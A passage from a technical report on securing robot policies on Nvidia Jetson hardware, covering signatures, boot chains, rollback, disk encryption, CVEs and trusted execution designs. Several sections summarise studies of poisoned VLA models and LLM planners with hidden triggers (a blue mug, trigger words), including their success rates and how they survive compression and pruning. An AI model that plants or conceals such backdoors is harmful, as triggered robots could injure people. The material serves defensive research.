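An old version passes the signature check because its signature is genuine. The installer accepted every old package until the researchers turned on its minimum-version check, which is off by default. It then rejected 966 of 1,000 old packages. The other 34 got through because it misread version numbers with unusual spacing or pre-release suffixes, a fault that should be easy to fix. The minimum version number also has to be stored where an attacker can't lower it, such as in a rollback counter in the chip.

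A signature check cannot detect a backdoor that was added before the release was signed. Qin and colleagues discuss two attacks on ordinary software that such a check would have missed. In 2024, a maintainer of the compression library XZ Utils, who had built up trust over about two years, put a backdoor into two official releases. In an attack that became public in December 2020, intruders tampered with the build system of the software company SolarWinds, which then signed the malicious updates and sent them to about 18,000 customers. A robot's owner could also sign a backdoor unknowingly, by fine-tuning a poisoned model like the one Zhou and colleagues made and then signing the result.

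Qin and colleagues suggest requiring several signatures on each release, for instance from two of three independent parties. This helps only if each party inspects the release before signing. They can inspect ordinary software by reading its source code, but they can't inspect a model by reading its 450 million weights, so they would have to test its behaviour.

### Testing for a hidden backdoor

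Ordinary tests measure how well a policy does its job, and a good backdoor barely affects that. On the pick-and-place task, the SmolVLA that Guo and colleagues poisoned succeeded in 87.8% of normal trials, compared with 91.0% for the clean version. A tester would need about 1,450 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. At 30 seconds a trial, each version would take 12 hours of robot time. The tester would also need a clean version for comparison, which a buyer usually doesn't have.

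Testers can also search for the trigger, which may work better than expected when the trigger is text. When Al Nahian and colleagues trained ten trigger words into one model, unrelated words set off the attack in up to 2.5% of cases. At that rate, if each attempt were independent, 100 instructions with random words added would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one harmful plan. The test is easy to run because a planner answers in text, so no motor has to move. Unrelated words might set off the attack less often in a model with only one or two triggers. The rate also depends on how the attacker chooses the triggers. With ten words chosen by more conventional means, it was as high as 71.6%.

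Searching for a trigger in a VLA model is much harder. Testers can vary the objects, starting postures and wording in simulation, but the number of combinations is enormous. They might come across a trigger as common as a blue mug by chance, but they would see only a robot failing at a task and would have to suspect that the mug caused the failure.

Older defences from image recognition did little to stop the attacks in the studies by Guo and Zhou. Zhou and colleagues' attack still succeeded 87.5% of the time after heavy image compression, presumably because a mug is still recognisable in a compressed image. Resetting a fifth of the model's modules left the success rate at 90.4%. Compression could hardly have worked against Guo and colleagues' attack, because its trigger isn't in the image. Removing up to 10% of the model's neurons didn't help either.

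*TMT* (2026) looks for backdoors while the policy is running, including on tasks that are new to the detector. It also gives preliminary results for purification, an attempt to remove a backdoor from the model. After purification, policies with three kinds of backdoor still succeeded in 91.8 to 94.6% of normal trials. These figures suggest that purification does little harm to normal behaviour, but they do not measure how often the trigger still works.

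Monitoring the robot's actions might catch some of the movements caused by a tampered policy, but *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested its monitor on corrupted or delayed images and drifting actions, not on backdoors.

Testing can therefore find a carelessly made backdoor but cannot show that a model has none. A signed list of the datasets used to train each model would also help. If one contributor to SmolVLA's public training data turned out to be malicious, owners could use the list to identify which models to withdraw, even if nobody ever found the trigger.

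### Who decides which publishers to trust

A valid signature is useful only if the robot trusts the right signers. In a central system, one authority issues certificates to publishers, and robots accept any publisher it has certified. The authority can revoke a stolen key for all robots, and a public log of signatures can reveal that someone has misused a key.

Qin and colleagues argue that robot owners should keep their own lists instead. Each site has a folder with the public keys of the publishers it accepts. The installer checks that the signature matches the package and then looks for the signer's key in the folder. Operators add a publisher by copying in a file and remove one by deleting it.

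They argue mainly that owners of the same robot have different needs. A hospital may accept only publishers that a medical regulator has cleared, while a defence site may not want to reveal whom it trusts. They add that many robots have no internet connection, that one or two engineers often look after dozens of robots, and that a bad installation can injure someone.

In a test, the researchers gave three installers different lists and offered them the same five packages from three publishers. One installer accepted only one package, and the other two each accepted a different set of four. When the researchers added a malicious publisher's key to one list, only the installer with that list accepted the malicious package. This shows that the software works as designed, but the result follows almost directly from having separate lists.

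Two facts weaken the argument about internet access. Qin and colleagues ran Cosign, a tool from the centrally organized Sigstore project, without a connection in their own speed comparison. And an offline robot cannot receive notice of a stolen key under either system until someone updates it.

Speed hardly matters for the choice. Checking a package with the local list took about 0.2 ms. However, the test used packages of about 5 KB on a Mac workstation, not a 900 MB policy on a robot.

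The greater weakness of local lists is that a stolen key is hard to withdraw. The system has no public log, no shared list of withdrawn keys and no built-in way to replace a key, so an operator has to delete the stolen key at every installation. That is manageable for a laboratory with a few robot arms, but the researchers concede that it would not work for a warehouse with 1,000 robots. They suggest a tool that distributes withdrawals across a fleet. An operator with such a tool would in effect be running a small central authority that only the operator controls.

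The folder also needs protection, because an attacker with root access, for instance through one of the Unitree flaws, could add a key to it and the installer would accept the attacker's packages as genuine.

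## Checking software and model files from power-on to loading

The installer that checks signatures is a file on the robot's drive, so it needs as much protection as its list of trusted publishers. Another program must check the installer before it runs, a third must check that program, and so on down to the root of trust. On a Jetson, the root of trust is the boot ROM (a small program built into the chip) and a set of fuses.

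### The boot chain on a Jetson

A fuse is a bit that someone can switch from 0 to 1 but never back. According to *Secure Boot*, Nvidia's developer guide for its Orin and Thor boards, the robot's manufacturer creates a key pair, keeps the private key and burns a 64-byte hash of the public key into the fuses. The boot software carries the full public key. At power-on, the boot ROM hashes this key and compares the result with the fuses. If they match, the ROM uses the key to check the signature on the first bootloader. An attacker can't substitute another key, because its hash would be different.

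Each bootloader then checks the next one before running it. The last is UEFI, the kind of firmware that also starts most PCs, which has its own keys. A platform key signs a key exchange key, which signs a database of accepted keys. UEFI accepts a file if the signer's certificate is in this database and not on a second list of forbidden certificates. According to OE4T, a community project for building Jetson systems, the TEE's operating system, OP-TEE, uses a key compiled into it to check the small programs it runs.

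| What is running | What it checks | With which key |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | First bootloader and its configuration | The manufacturer's key, whose hash is in the fuses |
| Later bootloaders | The next bootloader, OP-TEE and UEFI | The same key, or for UEFI a separate key built into the bootloader before it |
| OP-TEE | Its trusted applications | A key compiled into OP-TEE |
| UEFI | Operating system loader, kernel, hardware description, boot settings and initrd | Keys in the UEFI database |
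| Kernel | Its add-on modules, if the manufacturer turns this on | A key compiled into the kernel |
| Initrd | Nothing on the root file system, by default | None |

The initrd is a small temporary file system whose scripts find and open the main one, the root file system. The chain normally ends just before the root file system, which on the example arm holds Ubuntu, LeRobot, the inference software and the SmolVLA files.

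Manufacturers can turn on the fuse-based checks and the UEFI checks separately, but Nvidia strongly recommends using both. With the UEFI checks alone, someone who could rewrite the boot firmware could replace UEFI with a version that skips them. If a manufacturer turns on the UEFI checks from a running Ubuntu system, an administrator with the right key file can turn them off again, but if it turns them on while installing the system, only reinstalling it removes them.

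Manufacturers should also test whether these checks stop a device from starting with altered files. In a post on Nvidia's developer forum, *Secureboot Jetson orin agx testing*, elhamriothman described deliberately corrupting signed boot files. The board reported an invalid signature but started anyway. The first person to reply asked whether the user had enabled both sets of checks.

### From the kernel to the policy

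UEFI finishes before the inference software opens the weight file, so every boot check still passes if an attacker replaces SmolVLA's weights. The *Security* overview for Nvidia's Jetson Linux 39.2 lists features from secure boot to memory encryption, but none that verifies the root file system or model files. Older boards may check even less. In *Jetson Nano Secure Boot*, another forum post, a user of the original Jetson Nano reports that the boot checks stop at the bootloader, so the board will load any operating system.

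Nvidia's car computers verify the root file system with dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each block of a read-only file system when the kernel reads it from the drive. According to Nvidia's *Root Filesystem Changes*, other partitions have no integrity guarantee, so the system blocks programs stored on them from running.

The same feature could extend the chain on the example robot. The manufacturer would make the root file system read-only and put its dm-verity hash in the initrd. UEFI checks the initrd, whose scripts pass the hash to the kernel, and the kernel rejects any block that doesn't match. The root file system would also hold the list of trusted publishers and the loader, which reads the policy into memory. Each time the robot starts, the loader would check the signed manifest and hash every file listed in it. The policy could then stay on a writable partition, because the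 loader would detect any change.

An attacker with root access could no longer permanently add a key to the publisher list. They could still tamper with the loader in memory, but the change would disappear at the next restart.

The main drawback of dm-verity is inconvenience. Ubuntu normally writes logs, settings and updates throughout its file system, and with dm-verity even installing a Python package means building a new image. That is reasonable for a finished product but a nuisance in a laboratory. Banning programs from the writable partition also protects a robot less than one might expect, because Python would sit on the verified file system and could still run a script or load a malicious pickle file from the writable one.

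### Hashing a whole file or a single block

The simplest check hashes the entire file. It takes

*t* = *S* / *r*

where *S* is the file's size and *r* the hashing speed. For SHA-256, the developers of the cryptography library OpenSSL measured about 2.3 processor cycles per byte on Arm's Cortex-A57 with its built-in hashing instructions, and about 11.6 without them. At 1.5 GHz, that is roughly 650 and 130 MB per second. The Orin Nano has newer cores than the Cortex-A57, so the times below are estimates and probably a little too long.

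A hash tree makes it possible to check part of a file. The publisher's software splits the file into *n* blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes these hashes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single root hash remains. For four blocks with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, the root is

*H*(*H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄))

To check the third block, the robot computes *h*₃ and combines it with the stored *h*₄. It then combines the result with the stored hash of the first pair and compares the outcome with the root. Checking one block out of four takes two stored hashes, and checking one out of *n* takes about log₂ *n*. The publisher only has to sign the root.

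| | SmolVLA, 16-bit | 7 billion parameters, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 900 MB | 3.5 GB |
| Hashing the whole file, with hashing instructions | 1.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Hashing the whole file, without them | 7.0 s | 27 s |
| Number of 4 KB blocks | about 220,000 | about 854,000 |
| Stored hashes needed to check one block | 18 | 20 |
| Time to check one block, with hashing instructions | about 10 µs | about 10 µs |

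The whole check takes 1.4 seconds, which hardly matters at start-up. The loader can't repeat it at every inference, though, because the example robot's action chunks are only 633 ms apart.

The hash tree saves little work when the robot needs the entire file. SmolVLA uses essentially all its weights, so the robot eventually has to hash all 220,000 blocks. But the tree lets the six cores of the Orin Nano hash different blocks at once, which would ideally cut the hashing time from 1.4 seconds to about a quarter of a second. Without the tree, SHA-256 has to process the file in order from beginning to end. The tree also lets the robot check a block again whenever it rereads it from the drive.

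In dm-verity, each 4 KB block of the tree holds 128 hashes, so 900 MB of data needs three levels instead of 18. The tree takes up about 7 MB.

### The gap between checking and using a file

If a loader hashes a file and then opens it again to read it, another program with write permission could replace the file between the check and the second read. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

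A file can remain open to tampering long after its hash is checked at start-up, because many loaders map the file into memory instead of copying it. The operating system then reads each part from the drive only when the program first uses it, and may discard that part and read it again if memory runs short. The start-up check will not detect a change someone makes before a later read.

The remedy is for the loader to read the file once, into memory that other ordinary programs can't change, and to use exactly the bytes it hashed. If the loader reads the whole file and then copies the weights to their final place, it briefly holds them twice. The two copies together take 1.8 GB for SmolVLA and 7 GB for the larger policy, which is nearly all the memory on an 8 GB board.

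A more efficient loader copies and hashes the file piece by piece, and lets the policy run only if the final hash matches. This works for safetensors files but not for pickle files, which could run an attacker's code before the hash is complete.

Verified file systems also close the gap, because the kernel checks each block every time it reads one from the drive. For a policy on a writable partition, Linux offers fs-verity, which gives a single file its own hash tree and blocks further writes to that file. An attacker could still replace the file, so the loader has to open it first and then compare its root hash with the one in the manifest. Neither method detects changes to weights already in main memory. Detecting those would require repeated checks of that memory.

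### Updates and old versions

Owners need to be able to update the robot without giving attackers a way to bypass the chain of checks. Jetson boot firmware updates come in packages called capsules, and UEFI checks their signatures before installing them. The public key on the robot can't be used to forge an update, unlike the fixed key in Unitree's update files.

An interrupted update could leave the robot unable to start. Many systems therefore keep two copies of their software in separate slots. The robot installs the update in the idle slot, restarts from it and goes back to the old slot if the new software fails. On the Orin Nano, according to a third-party guide by ai-hpc, the two-slot layout duplicates the boot firmware, the kernel and the root file system. An owner could also keep two versions of the policy and switch to the new one only after it passes a few test movements. Two copies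 of SmolVLA would take up 1.8 GB of the drive.

Rollback protection has to stop an attacker from returning to flawed old software, but without blocking the robot's own recovery. Nvidia's *Rollback Protection* describes how the Orin boards do this. Each boot component has a version number *s*, and the board stores a minimum *m*:

- If *s* = *m*, the component loads.
- If *s* > *m*, it loads and the board can raise *m* to *s*.
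- If *s* < *m*, the board stops starting up.

The board stores the minimum version in 128 fuse bits and burns one more for each increase. At one increase a month, they would last more than ten years. Only one component, a configuration table, has its own fuses. The table, whose signature the board has already checked, lists the minimum versions of later components, including OP-TEE and UEFI. In Nvidia's example, a board with a minimum of 3 for UEFI won't start with version 1. When a board has two slots, the older configuration table determines whether the fuses change, so the robot can still fall back to the older version until both slots have the new one. The board raises the minimum in the fuses only if the manufacturer has burned a separate opt-in fuse.

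Nvidia's list of protected components ends with UEFI and its hardware description, so it excludes the kernel, the initrd, the root file system and the policy. To block an old SmolVLA release, a manufacturer could use Nvidia's method and store the minimum policy version in a protected component such as OP-TEE, where the loader could look it up, but withdrawing a policy would then require a firmware update.

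### Withdrawn keys and permanent fuses

A manufacturer also needs a way to revoke a stolen signing key. The fuses of an Orin board can hold the hashes of three public keys, and the board accepts boot software signed with any of the matching private keys. If the first private key leaks, the manufacturer signs an update with another key, and the update permanently disables the first. The second key can be revoked the same way, but the third can't. The manufacturer should keep the third private key offline for emergencies, because a thief could use it for as long as the boards are in service.

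All three keys have to be in the fuses when the board leaves the factory. Thor has room for 16 keys and can revoke 15 of them, though it won't revoke a key that either slot still needs. UEFI's keys are easier to replace because they are stored in rewritable memory, and a capsule can add a new key or block an old one.

Manufacturers can make private keys harder to steal by keeping them in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing the keys. Nvidia added support for signing boot images this way in Jetson Linux 36.4.4.

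Burning a fuse is irreversible, so mistakes are permanent. Once the manufacturer burns the fuse that ends the production stage, the chip blocks almost all further changes. Nvidia warns that burning fuses in the wrong order can make a board unusable, and recommends a trial run that changes nothing. If a manufacturer loses all its private keys, it can never install new boot firmware on boards that accept only firmware signed with those keys. *Problem with fuse burning*, a post on Nvidia's forum, describes an Orin Nano that still started Linux after its owner burned two keys, but no longer worked with Nvidia's tools for installing software.

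### Encrypting the drive

Someone left alone with the example robot for a few minutes could remove the NVMe drive, connect it to another computer and read any camera recordings, Wi-Fi passwords and private keys stored on the drive. Encryption can prevent this, but signatures don't.

Nvidia's *Disk Encryption*, written in 2022 for the AGX Orin and older boards, describes a method that needs no password from the user. The *Security* guide for Jetson Linux 36.5 still includes the feature. On an Orin, the process starts with a secret key in the fuses:

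1. OP-TEE uses the fused key to open an encrypted store, which contains a disk key.
2. A trusted application combines the disk key with the chip's serial number to derive a key that is unique to the board.
3. From that key and the drive's identifier, it derives a passphrase and gives it to the initrd.
4. The initrd uses the passphrase to unlock a master key stored on the drive. The kernel encrypts and decrypts all data with the master key from then on.
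5. The initrd tells the trusted application to refuse further requests until the next restart.

The drive's passphrase depends on secrets inside the chip, so a thief who takes only the drive gets data that looks random. If the whole robot is stolen, it will still unlock its own drive when the thief switches it on.

Encryption gives little protection once the robot has started. Nvidia says encryption doesn't stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in a running program or uses a stolen login. In both cases, the kernel decrypts files for the attacker as it would for any user. NIST's *CVE-2026-24148* (2026) describes an insecure default setting on Xavier and Orin boards that could expose encrypted data on devices with the same machine ID.

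Disk encryption, which Nvidia also presents as protection against tampering, only partly provides it. The encryption method, AES-XTS, doesn't check whether anyone has changed the data. An attacker without the key can't write chosen weights to the drive, but altering the encrypted file turns at least one 16-byte block, or eight weights in SmolVLA, into random data when the kernel decrypts it. The attacker could also restore an old policy by copying back encrypted data saved earlier from the same drive. The robot still needs a signed manifest or a verified file system to detect either change.

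The bootloader couldn't read the kernel and initrd if they were encrypted this way, so they stay unencrypted on a separate boot partition. The bootloader checks their signatures, but anyone with physical access to the drive can rewrite them.

### Published ways around the boot chain

Researchers and Nvidia itself have reported several flaws in this chain since 2025.

| Flaw | Boards | What an attacker could do | Fixed in |
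|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0148 | AGX Orin, IGX Orin | Load untrusted code through the recovery mode | Update announced in February 2025 |
| CVE-2025-33182 | Orin | Exploit faulty authentication in UEFI | Jetson Linux 35.6.3 |
| CVE-2026-24154 | Xavier, Orin, Thor | Pass harmful instructions to the initrd | 35.6.4 and 36.5 |
| ONEKEY's finding of 2026 | Xavier, Orin, Thor | Gain root access during start-up and obtain the disk key | 35.6.5, 36.5.2 and 39.2.1 |

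The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) reported that exploiting the recovery-mode flaw required physical access but no login. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* covers the UEFI flaw. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026), the third flaw in the table also requires physical access, and the affected boards include the Orin Nano. Nvidia disclosed a related mistake on the same day, 31 March 2026. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24153* (2026), the initrd left the trusted application for disk keys running. It had skipped the last of the five steps above, which Nvidia describes as crucial in its guide.

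The security company ONEKEY found the most serious flaw on 13 May 2026, during an audit. Kaiser explains in *Security Advisory* that a script in Nvidia's signed initrd didn't properly check the contents of an unsigned settings file. An attacker with physical access could use this to run commands as root while the trusted application was still answering requests. ONEKEY decrypted a root file system this way. As with the Unitree flaws, secure boot didn't prevent the attack because the vulnerable software was genuine. The affected versions included 35.6.4 and 36.5.0, the releases that had just fixed the March flaws.

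Nvidia removed the unsafe commands from the script and added checks on the settings. When ONEKEY published its advisory on 3 September, the 38.x versions for Thor still had no fix. For owners who can't update, Kaiser recommends putting a password on the firmware's setup menu and removing the pause that lets a user open it. He adds that to protect against more capable attackers, the manufacturer must burn its own secret key into the fuses. Boards without their own key rely on a default one, so an attacker could replace the encrypted store that holds the firmware's settings.

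Kaiser considers Nvidia's overall design sound, and the evidence mostly supports him. None of these reports describes a broken signature or a way to read the fuses. The two initrd flaws came from signed code that trusted unsigned input.

But installing the fixed version may not be enough, because an attacker could put back the old initrd, whose signature is still valid. The initrd is on the unencrypted boot partition, and Nvidia's rollback protection doesn't cover it. To prevent this attack, a manufacturer would have to sign the new boot files with a new UEFI key and then add the old certificate to the forbidden list.

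## Running the policy inside protected hardware

Start-up checks can't stop an attacker who later gains root access from rewriting the policy's weights in memory. If the policy ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE), even root could not read or change the weights. Some cryptographic methods also keep a computation secret from the computer that performs it, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude. That would increase SmolVLA's inference time from 112.5 ms to between about 11 seconds and 19 minutes, so practical designs rely on hardware.

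### Arm TrustZone and OP-TEE

The TEE on a Jetson uses TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides the system into two worlds. Linux and ordinary programs run in the normal world. The secure world has its own small operating system and its own memory, which the hardware prevents the normal world from reading or changing. Both worlds use the same processor cores, and a program called the secure monitor switches each core between the two worlds.

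On Jetson boards the secure world's operating system is OP-TEE, an open-source project that the engineering organisation Linaro maintains. According to Nvidia's *OP-TEE*, Jetson Linux 39.2 includes version 4.6.0. It runs trusted applications, such as the one that unlocks the drive. Nvidia's *Architecture* describes what happens when a Linux program needs one:

1. The program calls a function in OP-TEE's client library.
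2. The library passes the request to a driver in the Linux kernel, which passes it to the secure monitor.
3. The monitor hands the request to OP-TEE. On Thor it first goes through Hafnium, a small hypervisor (software that runs several operating systems side by side). Orin boards lack the hardware support for this layer.
4. OP-TEE selects the trusted application, which does the work.
5. The result returns to the program by the same route.

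A trusted application only responds to requests from the normal world, so it can sign something when asked but can't detect on its own that the arm is misbehaving and intervene. It also depends on Linux to start, because a Linux helper program loads it from the ordinary file system. An attacker with root access can't forge a trusted application without the signing key, but can delete an existing one or stop the helper.

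### Why the policy rarely fits

The secure world usually has far too little memory for a VLA policy. The bootloader reserves a fixed region for it, typically 10 to 32 MB according to *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The default on Jetson Thor is 80 MB, according to a reply in the forum thread *Does OP-TEE on Jetson Thor support hardware-accelerated encryption and decryption?* SmolVLA's weights take up 900 MB, more than 11 times that default. Even at 4 bits per weight, they would need 225 MB.

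Manufacturers can enlarge the region. Apache Teaclave's *Expanding TA Secure Memory on QEMUv8* describes an increase from 7 to 27 MB on an emulated Arm computer, which required changes to the emulator, the firmware and OP-TEE. But Linux can't use memory reserved for the secure world, and SmolVLA needs about 2 GB to run, a quarter of the Orin Nano's memory. Few people seem to have tried reserving so much. In *What are the maximal heap size and stack size for Trusted Applications*, a forum thread about older Jetson boards, a user wanted to keep 1.3 GB in the secure world, and the first person to reply doubted that the developers had considered or tested such a use.

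The GPU is a bigger obstacle than memory. Manufacturers usually assign accelerators to the normal world, and the accelerators' closed-source drivers don't run on OP-TEE. A policy in the secure world would therefore have to run on the CPU alone. The example arm runs out of commands after about a second, and inference on the Orin Nano's six CPU cores would probably take longer than that.

Moon and colleagues describe two projects that gave the secure world access to an accelerator. GPUReplay uses a minimal driver that can only repeat previously recorded GPU tasks. That might suit a robot policy, which performs nearly the same computation on new images each time, but the secure world would still need enough memory for the policy. StrongBox lets both worlds share the GPU, but requires changes to the secure monitor, the most privileged software on the chip. A robot manufacturer might be unable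 to make those changes, because chip vendors often keep the monitor proprietary.

Switching between worlds takes little time if it happens once per action chunk, but the delay grows if the software switches at every layer. SmolVLA's action expert runs ten times per inference, so protecting just one of its layers would take ten round trips.

### Keys or a few layers in the secure world

The simplest design keeps only keys in the TEE and runs the policy outside it at full speed. OP-TEE on Jetson includes a trusted application for PKCS #11, a standard interface for cryptographic keys, so a Linux program can request a signature without seeing the private key. This would have prevented simple copying of the G1 EDU's fixed secret key, which any program could read. An attacker with root access can still request signatures while they control the robot, but they can't copy the key and later use it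 to pose as the robot from another computer.

A second design puts only part of the network in the TEE. DarkneTZ runs the last layers in the secure world and leaves the earlier ones unprotected in the normal world. This mainly protects privacy, because the last layers are the most useful to an attacker trying to learn whether a particular example was in the training data.

ShadowNet is designed to hide more of the model. It disguises the weights of the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, and sends them to the accelerator. The secure world computes the layers in between, and the software disguises or restores the intermediate results each time they pass between the secure world and the accelerator. Moon and colleagues simulated this method with MobileNetV1, a small image classifier, on a Rockchip RK3588S. Their figures imply that inference took about 4.4 times as long as without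 protection.

If SmolVLA slowed by the same factor, it would take about 500 ms on the example arm, which just fits within the 633 ms between chunks. With the slower portable software that Nguyen and colleagues tested, it would take 1.6 to 2 seconds, and the arm would run out of commands. These estimates are rough because MobileNetV1 is a much smaller and simpler network than SmolVLA.

Neither system suits a robot whose weights are public. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) note in *VECODI* that neither lets anyone verify that a result is genuine. If the example arm kept only SmolVLA's last layers in the TEE, an attacker could corrupt the vision encoder, which would run outside it. The protected layers would then produce normal-looking motor commands from a false picture of the table.

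### A protected virtual machine with its own accelerator

ASGARD puts the whole network in a virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system. A host system can normally read the memory of the virtual machines it runs. ASGARD prevents this by building on pKVM, a version of Linux's hypervisor split into two parts. A small trusted part controls access to memory, while a larger part with no special privileges manages memory and processor time.

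The trusted hypervisor uses address translation to keep the host out of the virtual machine's memory. The virtual machine's operating system translates a program's addresses into what it treats as physical addresses, and the hypervisor translates those into real ones. The hypervisor also controls the tables that determine which real memory the host can reach, so it can leave the virtual machine's pages out of them. Hardware units called IOMMUs apply similar tables to devices that access memory directly, such as cameras and accelerators.

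ASGARD extends this protection to a neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator built into the chip:

1. During secure boot, the trusted hypervisor takes control of the translation tables, the IOMMUs and the NPU's reset function.
2. The host loads a virtual machine whose software the model's provider has signed.
3. The virtual machine proves its identity to the provider and receives the model over an encrypted connection. It keeps an encrypted copy on the drive for later starts.
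4. The hypervisor gives the virtual machine sole access to the NPU. When the virtual machine releases the NPU, the hypervisor resets it so that no weights remain inside.
5. The host passes inputs to the virtual machine through shared memory and receives the results the same way.

The virtual machine runs Linux, so Rockchip's NPU driver works without changes. The extra protection added about 2,000 lines of code to the trusted hypervisor's 12,000. The virtual machine's own software, which also has to be trustworthy, takes up 17.4 MB.

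Moon and colleagues tested six networks for images and text on the RK3588S. Inference times changed by −1.4% to +6.1%. Reducing interruptions lowered the slowdown most. When the NPU reaches an operation it doesn't support, it interrupts the processor, and the virtual machine has to hand control to the host and get it back. Grouping these operations cut the number of these handovers in a small text-generating network from 38 to 20, and its slowdown from 33.9% to 3.3%.

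Even a 33.9% slowdown would add only 38 ms to SmolVLA's inference on the example arm, so speed seems less of a problem than getting the design to work on a Jetson, whose GPU has its own drivers, reset procedure and pattern of interrupts. The networks were also small. The largest with a reported memory use needed about 55 MB, and each virtual machine had 512 MB, which is less than SmolVLA's weights alone.

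ASGARD is designed mainly to keep models secret, which leaves a weakness that matters more on a robot. The NPU's interrupts still go through the host, so an attacker who controls the host can signal that a computation has finished when it hasn't. The next layers may then run on incomplete results. Moon and colleagues treat this mainly as an unlikely way to steal weights, and suggest that the hypervisor could check whether interrupts are genuine. On a robot, the wrong results could cause a dangerous movement even if the attacker steals nothing.

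### Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), an extension for newer Arm processors, builds a similar separation into the hardware. Its protected virtual machines, called realms, run in a separate "realm world". The ordinary hypervisor still allocates their memory and processor time but can't read what that memory contains. Each realm has to trust the Realm Management Monitor, firmware with about 27,000 lines of code, but not the hypervisor, which has roughly 300,000.

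Realms can use ordinary memory as needed, so they aren't limited to TrustZone's small fixed region. They are also protected from the secure world. ASGARD's virtual machines lack this protection because privileged software in the secure world can read all of the normal world's memory, including the trusted hypervisor's.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) used realms to protect an AI agent, which is a language model combined with software that lets it plan tasks and use other programs. The agent's control software, the language model and outside applications run in separate realms. Each realm proves which software it has loaded before its owner sends it any secrets. The realms then exchange data through memory that Linux can't read.

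The researchers knew of no commercial hardware with CCA, so they used OpenCCA, a research prototype, on a Radxa Rock 5B board. This lets them run the software and estimate its cost, but the slowdown on a real CCA chip could differ. They tested a chatbot and a travel planner with two language models, and compared the realms with ordinary Linux processes:

| Agent and model | Linux processes | Realms |
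|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT2-Medium (437 MB) | 93.5 s | 98.3 s |
| Chatbot, Llama-3.2-1B (773 MB) | 277.8 s | 289.6 s |
| Travel planner, GPT2-Medium | 163.8 s | 170.8 s |
| Travel planner, Llama-3.2-1B | 462.3 s | 485.2 s |

These are median times over nine queries. Total time rose by at most 5.15%, and inference time alone by up to 6.6%. In three of the four cases, most of the extra time came from using virtual machines, not from CCA's added protection.

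The larger model is close to SmolVLA in size, so the experiment suggests that realms can hold a small VLA policy. But the models ran only on the CPU, which made them far too slow for a robot. Abdollahi and colleagues expect an upcoming CCA extension to let realms use GPUs and NPUs securely.

| Design | What it protects | What it has to trust | Test hardware | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
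| Keys only | Keys from copying, but not from misuse by root | Secure monitor, OP-TEE and the trusted application | No specific test, but Jetson boards support it | Not measured, and inference stays outside |
| Part of the network, as in ShadowNet | Mainly the secrecy of the weights | The secure world, including its inference code | RK3588S, in a simulation of the method | About 4.4 times the normal time |
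| ASGARD | The whole model while it runs | Trusted hypervisor, secure world and the virtual machine's software | RK3588S with NPU | −1.4% to 6.1% |
| AgenTEE | The model, agent software and applications | CCA hardware and firmware, and the software in the realms | Radxa Rock 5B without CCA hardware, processor only | Up to 5.15% |

The published tests of these systems ran image recognition, text processing and AI agents. None ran a VLA policy in a closed loop, where the robot moves, takes new images and computes its next movement from them.

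### Verifiable inference on a microcontroller

VECODI also lets an outsider check that a result came from the right model and a real sensor reading. Kiri and colleagues built it for microcontrollers, tiny computers such as those that control individual motors or sensors. Their test board has a Cortex-M33 processor, 192 KB of ordinary memory and 64 KB of secure memory. The network, a small version of the ResNet image classifier, takes up 76 KB, which is about 1/12,000 the size of SmolVLA's weights but still too large for the secure memory.

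The researchers therefore keep the inference code in the normal world and let a small program in the secure world guard it. Between runs, the secure world blocks all access to the code and the secret part of the model. When an authorized user requests a result, the secure world turns off interrupts so that no other program can take over the processor, then unlocks the memory and starts the inference code. After the run, it erases the working memory, locks everything again and signs a proof that links the result to the code, the model and the request.

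The inference code reads the camera sensor and runs the network in one uninterrupted run, so a compromised operating system cannot replace the image before it reaches the network. The person checking the proof doesn't need to see the image.

The protection added 0.83 ms to an inference of 1,161 ms, or 0.07%. Signing the proof took another 230 ms, which the researchers left out of this comparison because an unprotected system would also have to sign its results. With a camera connected, inference took an average of 1,428.4 ms with protection and 1,427.6 ms without it.

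The secure world needed 1,523 lines of code, compared with 34,865 if it had also contained the inference software. A bug in that software could still produce wrong results, but it wouldn't give an attacker the secure world's keys. The researchers tried once each to read protected memory, reuse an old request and exceed the permitted number of inferences, and the board blocked every attempt. These tests check the basic design but are not a thorough security test.

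The method has two drawbacks for a robot. For more than a second, the microcontroller can't respond to anything else, including a signal that a joint has reached its limit. The proof covers only what happens after data reaches the chip, so someone could connect a fake camera and still get a valid proof.

### Confidential computing on graphics chips

In data centres, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect virtual machines from the cloud provider's own software. However, Forough and colleagues point out that these processor features don't protect data in the GPU's memory. Nvidia's H100 GPU extends the protection to its own memory and computation, so a model's weights and intermediate results stay hidden there too.

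Running the policy inside protected hardware could help a robot that uses a remote policy server, because the cloud provider could then neither read the robot's camera images nor alter the policy during inference. The robot would still have to verify that it was connected to the right server.

Jetson Thor's Blackwell GPU is from a newer generation than Nvidia's H100, but Thor does not seem to support confidential computing, according to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor*. According to the same reply, confidential computing and TDISP, a protocol for connecting devices securely to protected virtual machines, are only for discrete GPUs, which are separate from the main processor.

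Nvidia's documentation for Jetson Linux 39.2 lists OP-TEE, a firmware TPM and memory encryption among the security features, but not confidential computing on the GPU. Memory encryption is no substitute, because it protects the contents of the memory chips from someone with physical access, not from someone with root access. The release highlights mention a preview feature that divides Thor's GPU into several parts. This can keep workloads apart, but it isn't designed to hide them from the operating system. The omission of GPU confidential computing from the documentation doesn't prove that the hardware lacks it, but a manufacturer shouldn't design a robot that depends on it.

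### Weaknesses of TrustZone and OP-TEE

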